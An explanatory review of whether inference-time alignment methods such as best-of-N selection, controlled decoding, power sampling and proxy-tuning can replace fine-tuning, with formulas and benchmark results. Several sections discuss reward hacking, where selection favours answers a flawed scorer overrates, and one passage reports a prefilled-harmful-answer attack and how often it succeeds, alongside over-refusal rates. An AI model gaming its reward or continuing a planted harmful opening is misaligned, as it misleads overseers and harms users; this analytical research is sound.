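# Can inference-time alignment replace fine-tuning when tasks vary widely?

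## Changing the weights or changing the decoding

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a vast amount of writing, mostly from the web, which makes it fluent but not yet much use as an assistant. For example, it may follow a question about the capital of France with another about the capital of Germany (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Alignment means making the model's output match what people want, such as following an instruction, keeping to safety rules or getting a sum right.

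Fine-tuning trains a model further, changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and either steers the output as the model produces it or picks among finished outputs ("inference" means running a trained model). Some researchers have several fixed models, each already aligned to some task or preference, write one answer together, so that a new task or preference would need no new training. Whether that works when the tasks differ widely is still disputed.

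### How a model writes, and how fine-tuning changes it

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. A decoding procedure then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call a model seen in this way a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing the next action.

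Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to change a policy. People or stronger models write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds human judgements of quality to training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account, and describes how the team turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to favour high-scoring answers. The contractors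 preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

A reward model turns comparisons into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If one answer scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time.

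*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. The step is larger when the current model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Lambert reads the comparisons as putting DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning, but developers still use it widely because it is much simpler to run.

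### The objective they share

RLHF and DPO look very different in practice and pursue the same goal. Write p for the reference model (the starting model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced), q for the aligned policy, and r for the reward of an answer. The goal is to find the q that maximises

average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ p).

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of log(q/p) over answers drawn from q. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as q puts weight on answers that p rarely gives. The number β sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. On other text, a high score may not indicate a good answer, a failure known as reward hacking. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing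 onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution, which researchers knew well before DPO:

q(answer) = p(answer) × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. In words, the aligned probability is proportional to the reference probability times the exponential of the reward divided by β. Take a prompt with only three possible answers, and set β to 1:

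| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Aligned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

The average reward rises from 0.4 to about 1.02, at a KL divergence of about 0.34, for a net score of 0.68. A policy that always gave answer C would earn the full reward of 2, but its divergence of 2.30 would bring its net score to −0.30, below the reference model's. With β at 0.5, the optimal probabilities move further from the reference model, to about 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71.

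In the table, answer A remains more likely than answer B even though A has no reward. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a general property of the optimum: a worse answer stays more likely wherever the reference model's bias towards it outweighs the difference in reward divided by β. The same formula makes rare answers hard to reach. If the reference model gave an excellent answer a probability of one in a million, that answer would need a reward about 13.5 points above A's to become as likely as A. The amount of probability the fixed model already gives to good answers is called coverage, and it matters a great deal for any method that cannot change p.

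The formula does not describe all current fine-tuning. Since 2025, developers have put much of their effort into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code runs. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty for this stage, because such rewards are harder to game and removing the penalty gives the model more room to explore. A decoding method that reproduced q perfectly would match a preference-tuned model, but it would not be guaranteed to match a model that had changed greatly during long training without a penalty.

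### Sampling the same distribution without training

Fine-tuning stores an approximation of q in new weights, and the model still needs only one pass through the network per token. A decoding method keeps p in the weights and is meant to sample from q during generation.

The formula cannot be applied directly because computing Z requires scoring every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible answers that are only ten tokens long. The model also has to choose tokens one at a time, but the reward comes only at the end. The decoder therefore needs a forecast at each step, which the value function, or Q-function, provides. This function gives the final reward expected if a given token comes next and a given policy generates the rest.

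The expected reward of an unfinished answer depends on which policy completes it. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small separate network, a "prefix scorer", to predict the average final reward when the reference model completes the answer. At each step, the decoder scales each candidate token's value by a strength setting, which corresponds to 1/β, and multiplies the reference model's probability for that token by the exponential of the result.

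Suppose that, of the three answers, A opens with the token "No", and B and C both open with "Yes". The reference model says "Yes" with probability 0.3 and then continues to B twice as often as to C, so the value of "Yes" is 4/3 and that of "No" is 0. The decoder gives "No" a weight of 0.7 and "Yes" a weight of 0.3 × exp(4/3), or about 1.14. After the same step at the second token, A, B and C have probabilities of about 0.38, 0.26 and 0.36, close to the optimum of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37 but not equal to it. The plain average undervalues "Yes" because it does not account for the decoder's second chance to steer towards C. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the whole-answer objective of RLHF and DPO.

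For an exact match, the value must be calculated with the aligned policy itself writing the rest of the text, and with its KL penalty deducted. In the example, this raises the value of "Yes" from 1.33 to 1.45, and the probabilities then agree with the table. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives this token-level form of the optimum. It also proves that the logits of any language model (the raw scores it gives each token before they become probabilities) are an optimal Q-function for some reward, and that DPO fits that reward to human preferences. An aligned model therefore already contains a value function for the preference on which its developers trained it. This makes cooperation between models look promising, but difficulties arise when the task has a different reward.

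### Three operations on fixed models

Surveys classify decoding methods differently. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) distinguishes changing the logits, generating and ranking candidates, and tree search. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also includes prompts that give the model examples or rules before it begins to write. Three basic operations, which many methods combine, are enough for the comparison with fine-tuning.

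The standard way to select among finished answers is best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. It needs no access to the model's internals, but *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) notes that the base model's ability to produce good candidates limits any such method.

A system can reweight tokens, as in the example with "Yes" and "No". This requires the model's probabilities at every step, which many commercial services do not provide in full. In a blockwise method, which falls between selecting and reweighting, the decoder draws several continuations of a few dozen tokens each, keeps the best one and continues from it.

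Decoding-time methods can also switch between models or mix them. In token-level switching, one model from a pool supplies each token. Mixing adds the logits of several models, which amounts to multiplying their probabilities and rescaling. In *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a router does both by choosing an expert for each token and then adding its own logits to the expert's. Model merging counts as changing the weights, because it averages or otherwise combines the weights of several models into one new set.

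Methods called "training-free" often depend on trained models. The prefix scorer of Mudgal and colleagues is a trained network, and so is the router in FusionRoute. The method of Berdoz and colleagues compares a DPO model with its predecessor at each token, so it requires running DPO first. Methods that switch between aligned models require a pool of fine-tuned models. The serious claim is therefore only that developers who already have some aligned models could stop training a new one for each further task.

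### Why anyone wants this, and what varies

People disagree about what a good answer is, and one set of weights reflects one compromise between their preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and the researchers themselves. Serving thousands of preferences by fine-tuning would require thousands of training runs, or at least thousands of adapters (small sets of added weights). For this reason, *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) calls RLHF impractical for personalised or highly specialised alignment. Mudgal and colleagues used separate scorers, so they could change the balance between helpfulness and length at inference time, whereas PPO (the usual algorithm in RLHF) or DPO would have needed retraining for each new balance.

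Training also takes a lot of compute. Lambert quotes figures for Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights. Its makers ran supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. They later continued the reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours for that stretch alone. Working out a training recipe can take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final runs. These figures are for a general-purpose model, though, and adapting one to a narrow preference takes far less compute. Pan and colleagues concede in a footnote that adapters significantly reduce the compute needed, and they rest more of their case on the need for data and on outsiders' lack of access to the weights of many leading models.

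Tasks vary in the skills they require, such as proving a theorem or recalling a fact, and in their domain, such as chemistry or law. They also vary in the preferences they serve and the length of response they need. Of the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI in the InstructGPT period, 45.6% asked for free generation of text, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for brainstorming and 4.2% asked for summaries. Chakraborty and colleagues stress that tasks can make conflicting demands, since a summary must stick to its source while a poem should not, and a general reader will not follow an explanation written for a doctoral student. They express a new task's demands as a target reward, and argue that a model tuned to one reward adapts badly when the target reward is very different.

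That argument is weaker than it sounds. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions about code, and sometimes in languages other than English, from very few examples of either. It got worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, but mixing ordinary text prediction into the training removed much of the loss. Developers of the largest models have also recently used specialists. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 was built from nine separately trained experts and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten. In each case, the developers distilled the experts into one final model, which learned from the experts' probabilities on answers it wrote itself. Specialisation is clearly useful here, but these developers chose not to keep the specialists separate and combine them at the moment of use.

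### What "substitute" can mean

Claims that decoding can replace fine-tuning are hard to compare, because they set different bars.

The lowest standard for replacing fine-tuning is an equal score on one known task. Mudgal and colleagues met it in 2024 with a small Google model. At a similar KL divergence, their blockwise decoder won more comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness than PPO did, but their token-by-token decoder hardly improved on the trained models.

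Matching fine-tuning on many tasks at once is harder than on one, because a method must also identify what kind of task it faces. Xiong and colleagues test this by including mathematics, code and instruction following in a single evaluation, with a fine-tuned model among the comparisons.

No one can prepare the fixed models or a router for an unseen task. The system receives only a target reward, or perhaps just a description of what someone wants. The case for cooperation without retraining depends most heavily on such tasks, but it is hard to test fairly. Training the fine-tuned model on the new reward gives it an advantage, while leaving out that training means it no longer represents the fine-tuning that cooperation is meant to replace.

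A fair comparison should also give both methods the same compute, so if a decoder draws 16 answers, the fine-tuned model should be allowed 16 too. Mudgal and colleagues ran this comparison with 4, 8 and 16 parallel samples, and their decoder stayed ahead of a DPO model with best-of-N when the reward was the length of the reply. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they tested the decoder only on top of a DPO model, with four samples, and it matched best-of-N on that same model. Matching compute per answer still leaves out training, which fine-tuning does once for all later answers, while a decoder uses extra compute on every answer. That extra compute is trivial next to a training run when one person uses a preference for a hundred questions, but it soon exceeds the training compute when a service answers millions of similar questions a day.

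## Picking the best of many samples from one model

Best-of-N is the simplest substitute for fine-tuning. It needs only one fixed model and one scorer, usually a reward model. The model independently samples N answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

This works only if at least one of the N answers is good and the scorer ranks a good one first. If a single draw is good with probability p, the chance that N draws hold at least one good answer is

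1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the model writes a good answer with probability p = 0.01, N = 100 draws have a 63% chance of including at least one good answer, and 300 draws have a 95% chance. If p is one in a million, 100 draws have a 0.01% chance, and reaching 63% takes about a million draws.

Best-of-N can return only answers that appear among its N draws, so it can raise an answer's probability at most N-fold. In the earlier example, the model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and C has the highest reward. Best-of-4 returns C 34% of the time, and best-of-20 returns it 88% of the time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) bounds the resulting KL divergence from the fixed model above by log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.6 for 100 draws and 5.9 for 1,000.

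### Coverage and the scorer's error

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how good such a method can be when the scorer makes mistakes. The paper assumes a true reward that the system never has access to, such as whether a proof is correct, and a reward model that approximates it. It measures failure by regret, the true reward that a good comparison policy would earn on the prompt minus the true reward of the answer the method returns.

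Their results depend on two quantities. One is the reward model's error, ε², which is the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over answers that the fixed model generates. This average can be small even when the reward model's scores are far off for answers that the fixed model almost never generates.

The coverage coefficient, C, is the average ratio of the comparison policy's probability for an answer to the fixed model's, taken over the answers that the comparison policy generates. A low C means good coverage. On a task with only right and wrong answers, the natural comparison policy is the fixed model restricted to its right answers. This restriction makes each right answer 1/p times as likely, so C = 1/p. In the two cases above, C is 100 and one million.

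Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret below ¼ × √(C × ε²), however much computation it uses. Lowering p from one in a hundred to one in a million raises this bound 100-fold, and the reward model's typical error would have to shrink 100-fold to offset this. Poor coverage therefore requires a much more accurate reward model as well as more draws.

### Why a large N leads to reward hacking

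For best-of-N itself, with rewards between 0 and 1 and leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee is

regret ≤ C/N + ε × √N.

The C/N term shrinks with more draws because a good answer is more likely to be among them. The other term grows because more draws also include more of the rare answers that the reward model overrates. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is lowest at about 740 draws, where it is 0.41. With ten times as many draws, it rises to 0.87.

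Huang and colleagues also constructed problems in which performance does fall as N grows, because a rising bound alone does not prove that it will. In these problems, the fixed model has good coverage, yet the regret of best-of-N is at least about ε × √N. They also show that even with the best choice of N, best-of-N can have a regret of about ε^(2/3), while the lower bound for other methods is proportional to ε. For an ε of 0.001, that is 0.01 against 0.001. These are worst cases, and best-of-N does better on many real tasks.

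Best-of-N is close to optimal under a stricter measure of coverage, the largest ratio between the two policies instead of the average ratio, but N must be slightly larger than that largest ratio. The two measures can differ enormously when quality comes in degrees, but they coincide on right-or-wrong tasks, where best-of-N with a well-chosen N therefore does about as well as any method can.

At large N, the outcome depends on the highest-scoring samples. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the method as a competition between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones, and derives four patterns of scaling, including steady improvement and reward hacking. If scores follow bell curves, reward hacking can occur when the scores of wrong answers vary widely. A reward model that ranks typical answers well can therefore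 still fail when choosing among thousands.

The problem also occurs outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into actions, and found that a larger N increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic scores. Picking a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, helped modestly. With 75 candidates, the better settings safely completed about 8 to 9 percentage points more tasks than the unsteered model, which safely completed 43.8%. No single setting was best on both safe completion and violations for every kind of scoring error.

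### Limiting how far the scores can pull

In best-of-N, the number N sets both how hard the system searches and how far it trusts the scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm they call InferenceTimePessimism, which works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the fixed model and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these answers equals 1. This expression is each answer's weight, and a larger β makes the method more cautious.
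3. Go through the answers in turn, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any answer could have. Return the first one accepted.

The method never returns answers that score below the threshold. Above it, an answer's weight grows linearly with its score, whereas in the formula behind RLHF it grows exponentially. This amounts to replacing the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more.

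Suppose the model in the example also writes a worthless answer D once in a thousand draws, and the reward model wrongly scores it 10. With β = 1, the exponential formula gives D a probability of about 92%. Best-of-N returns D whenever it turns up, which happens in 63% of runs with 1,000 draws and in over 99% with 5,000. The straight-line weights give D a probability of about 1%, and more draws do not change that.

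With β set to about ε/√C, the algorithm's regret is within a constant factor of the lower bound, and its guarantee does not worsen as N grows. It needs roughly √C/ε samples. Since nobody knows C or ε for a real prompt, the user has to tune β.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark. They used five small open models and four reward models, and drew about 20,000 answers per prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single answer for one of the models, Mistral-7B. Best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism both use 8,192 answers per prompt, and InferenceTimePessimism uses the best β.

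| Task and method | OASST (smallest reward model) | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | +4.2% | +25.4% | +57.3% | +53.2% |
| MATH, best-of-N | −20.1% | +47.5% | +133.1% | +102.1% |
| MATH, InferenceTimePessimism | +10.3% | +46.2% | +129.6% | +91.4% |

The choice of reward model matters far more than the choice of algorithm. With OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N does worse than taking the first answer. With ArmoRM, it beats InferenceTimePessimism by ten points on GSM8K. The comparison gives InferenceTimePessimism an advantage, because the experimenters tuned β but left N at 8,192. They report that best-of-N does about as well when N is well tuned, as their theory predicts for right-or-wrong tasks. On one GSM8K question they examined closely, ArmoRM's highest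 score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one, so drawing more samples could only help.

### Choosing N from logged data

A user who keeps best-of-N needs to know how large N should be. The best score among N answers keeps rising after real quality has begun to fall, so the scores alone cannot be used to choose N. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, estimate the real quality for each N from logs with one answer and one true reward, such as a user's rating, per prompt.

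Best-of-N depends only on how the answers rank. If a fraction F of the model's answers score below a given answer, best-of-N makes that answer N × F^(N−1) times as likely as a single draw would. With N = 100, this factor is about 37 for an answer at the 99th percentile and almost zero for a middling one. Weighting the logged rewards by this factor gives an estimate of the reward best-of-N would have produced, without access to the model's probabilities. Adding a model that predicts rewards makes the estimate less noisy, and the logged rewards correct that model's mistakes.

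One selection rule picks the N with the highest estimate. The more careful rule, Safe Improvement, picks the N with the highest lower confidence limit on its gain over a single answer. If no limit is above zero, it uses a single answer.

Schweisthal and colleagues tested three small models with two reward models on GSM8K, storing 512 answers per problem. With Skywork, a good reward model, best-of-256 raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points for Gemma-2-2B, 16 for Llama-3.2-3B and 3 for Qwen3.5-4B. With OASST, it raised accuracy by 4.2 points for Gemma, the weakest model, but lowered it by 0.5 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen.

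For Qwen with OASST, the best choice was not to select. The rule that picks the N with the highest estimate chose a harmful N in 73% of repetitions, compared with 14% for Safe Improvement. Where selection works, the safer rule gains less. With Gemma and Skywork, its average gain was 20.6 points, down from 22.9. The estimates also become less reliable at large N, since at 256 draws the 3,973 logged prompts provide about as much information as 25. Applying either rule to a new kind of task would require a log of true rewards for that task, and collecting those rewards is part of the work that training requires.

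### Does fine-tuning add abilities?

Enough samples and a good enough scorer could replace fine-tuning if it only raises the probability of answers the model could already write, but not if it adds answers the model would practically never write. Researchers have debated which is true mostly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries, to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested mathematics, code and visual reasoning, mostly with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights, and gave both versions the same prompts without worked examples. The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a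 benchmark of scientific and mathematical problems, the original 32-billion-weight model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries.

During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The untrained model could solve almost every problem from the AIME 2024 competition that the trained model could. Lucky guesses do not explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's reasoning behind its rarest successes on GSM8K, they found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved.

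Their paper reports an important exception for distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning that a stronger model wrote. Distillation raised pass@k well above the untrained model's at every k they plotted. Distillation is also fine-tuning, so their evidence doesn't show that fine-tuning in general adds nothing. It concerns training in which a model learns only from its own attempts.

Pass@k also assumes a perfect checker, because one right answer among 256 counts as a success. Thorough tests come close to that for code, but nothing comparable exists for a request for advice. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to judge practical usefulness.

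### Sharpening the fixed model without a scorer

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get the benefit of reinforcement learning without training or a checker. They sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α > 1 and rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. This makes likely answers even more likely, so it can help only if the model tends to give right answers more probability than wrong ones.

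Lowering the temperature, a standard setting, differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. With α = 4, the power distribution produces the first opening 61% of the time. Sharpening token by token produces it only 16% of the time, because it uses each opening's total probability, 0.4 against 0.6, regardless of how that total is divided among answers.

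Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeated rewriting. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The sampler then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the probability the model assigns to each version. After ten attempts, it moves to the next block. On typical mathematics answers, this generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) later reached comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster by developing many candidates in parallel.

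Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. They trained with it on MATH problems only. Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, were:

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
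| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |

Power sampling's results are impressive for a method without training, and they hold across four quite different tasks. But low temperature alone achieves about three quarters of the gain on MATH500. On code and general requests, power sampling beat a model trained only on mathematics, which shows that it transfers better, not that it would beat training on code. With Phi-3.5-mini, the third model, power sampling scored 73.2% on HumanEval and GRPO scored 13.4%. GRPO's score was below the untrained model's 21.3%, which suggests that this training run went badly.

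Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, got a different result from a harder test of the same sampler on newer Qwen3 models. On MATH-500, the sampler raised the 4-billion-weight model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On recent AIME problems, which are much harder, the sampler was no better than always taking the most likely token. With the 8-billion-weight model, it did worse than ordinary sampling. Long answers were part of the problem, as the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

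Zhang and colleagues then ran the trained and untrained models side by side. The untrained model generated the text, but where the two models differed on the most likely next token, the decoder used the trained model's choice. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Starting the untrained model's output with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough to raise accuracy to 13.2%. With 256 tries, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

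The untrained model could therefore already produce nearly all of the text in a good solution. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that such training changes the distribution of outputs but leaves the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors much as they were. But the trained model was still needed for the few decisions that mattered. When Zhang and colleagues kept the opening word but used the untrained model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

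### Replies to the claim that training adds nothing

Several papers from 2026 dispute the conclusion of Yue and colleagues. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems instead of the average. During training, the model became able to solve a noticeable share of the problems it had failed in all 256 tries before training, both on mathematics similar to the training data and on a separate benchmark. At the same time, it lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains, so the average can fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems.

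Chance accounts for some of that effect. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a second round with the unchanged model would also find new solutions. The paper's other result is harder to attribute to chance. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on difficult benchmarks.

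Results differ partly because of how training works. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing from a prompt when every attempt fails. With ordinary training, the model therefore learns from problems it can already sometimes solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting abilities. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the severity of the limit depends on the starting model, the task and the length of training.

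Part of the dispute is about words. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so in a strict sense training never creates an answer from nothing. The important difference is how far each method can raise that probability. Training can raise a solution's probability from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and further training on the more frequent successes can raise it again. What the model learns on one problem can also carry over to another. Best-of-N starts again from one in 10,000 on every prompt and can raise the probability at most N-fold, whatever scorer it uses.

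### What coverage means when tasks vary

Coverage depends on both the model and the prompt, so one model can have high coverage on some tasks and very little on others. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* ran best-of-64 with a single reward model on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across several tasks. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 92.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 44.1% to 52.5% on the broader MMLU-Pro. Needless refusals of harmless requests fell from 6.0% to 0.4%. The model already did fairly well on all of these tasks.

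The same experiment included an attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and the model has to continue. The attack succeeded 54.0% of the time against ordinary sampling and 34.3% against best-of-64. After such an opening, refusals may be so rare that 64 samples often contain none, or the reward model may fail to pick a refusal when there is one. The success rate alone does not show which explanation is right, and a better reward model would help only when the samples include a refusal.

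Average accuracy can be a misleading guide to how much repeated sampling will help on mixed tasks. Suppose a model answers half of its prompts correctly one time in five and the other half one time in a million, so its average accuracy is about 10%. If it had a 10% chance on every prompt, then drawing 100 samples and picking the best with a perfect scorer would give a correct answer to almost all of them. In this mixture, the same method succeeds on only about half the prompts, and drawing 10,000 samples would add only about half a percentage point. The remaining prompts need further training or, possibly, other fixed models that are more likely to answer them correctly.

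## A small aligned model guiding a large unaligned one

Best-of-N can do little for a prompt when the model almost never writes a good answer to it. Adding a second fixed model can change how likely each answer is. In the simplest pairing, a large base model (one without alignment training) writes most of the answer, and a small aligned model steers it. Small models cost much less to train, so if this worked well enough, developers could align one small model and leave the large ones unchanged.

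### Alignment changes few tokens

In 2023, Lin and colleagues analysed Meta's Llama 2 models and found that alignment greatly changed the token probabilities at only a small set of positions, mostly for stylistic words such as "Sure". *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) reports a similar measurement on Llama 2, Google's Gemma 2 and OLMo, an open model family from the research institute Ai2. The aligned models answered 200 questions from each of three datasets, covering arithmetic, general knowledge and everyday instructions. The researchers checked every token position and called it alignment-related if the aligned model's first choice ranked fourth or lower in the base model's predictions.

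At most positions, the two models had the same first choice. They disagreed mostly where the base model was uncertain, that is, where its most likely token had a low probability. When that probability fell below 0.1, the first choices differed more than 90% of the time. For Llama-2-70b on arithmetic, a cut-off of 0.5 caught over 90% of the alignment-related positions while flagging fewer than 15% of all positions. A decoder can therefore guess, without running an aligned model, where one would choose a different token.

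Fei and colleagues checked whether a small aligned model could choose the word at these positions in place of a large one. On arithmetic, the large aligned model's first choice was among the small model's top three 83% of the time for Llama 2, but only 38% of the time for OLMo.

In these measurements, the base model always had the aligned model's text as context. On its own, it might never begin a step-by-step solution, and one different word near the start can change everything after it. Changing a few tokens can therefore change the answer substantially.

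### Adding the difference between two small models

The formula behind RLHF provides one way to move alignment from a small model to a large one. Under that formula, dividing an aligned model's probabilities by its starting model's recovers the reward term, up to a constant. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, took this ratio from a small pair of models and applied it to a large base model. In their method, emulated fine-tuning, the decoder computes the following for every possible next token:

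large base logit + (small aligned logit − small base logit).

It then turns the results into probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method by asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Here is one step of it, with invented logits for three tokens:

| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small aligned | Combined logit | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.04 |
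| Paris | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Beijing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.11 |

On its own, the large base model gives the year a probability of 0.71 and the right city 0.26. The small aligned model favours places over dates, as the question requires, but gives each city 0.49. Combining them works because the difference between the two small models' logits lowers the year's probability, while the large model's logits separate the cities. Subtracting the small base model's logits also cancels errors that the small model had before alignment, so the result would be the same if both small models' logits for Beijing were two points higher. If the large model had given the cities equal logits, the combination would not have separated them.

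The method is an approximation when the models differ in size, because the decoder rescales at each token instead of once over all possible answers.

Mitchell and colleagues tested this approach on three model families with prompts from two datasets. On average, a large base model guided by a small aligned one achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model has over a small one. Helpfulness depended more on the size of the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 judged both qualities. In a separate check of 100 answers, it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error, but when the researchers reviewed 30 of the disagreements, they mostly sided with GPT-4.

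*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied the same rule under the name proxy-tuning and compared it with fine-tuning on standard benchmarks. A pair of 7-billion-weight models guided Llama-2-70b. The last column shows the share of the performance gap between the base and fine-tuned models that guidance closed.

| Test | Base | Guided | Fine-tuned | Share of gap closed |
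|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (instructions, % wins) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic, % right) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (% right) | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open answers (% true and informative) | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap on average, but that average combines complete success on toxicity with about half the gain on arithmetic. The base model's low starting scores also exaggerate the method's benefit. The model received bare questions, which base models often fail to treat as questions. Fei and colleagues put three example exchanges in the prompt and got 47.3% on GSM8K from the same base model, above proxy-tuning's 32.0%.

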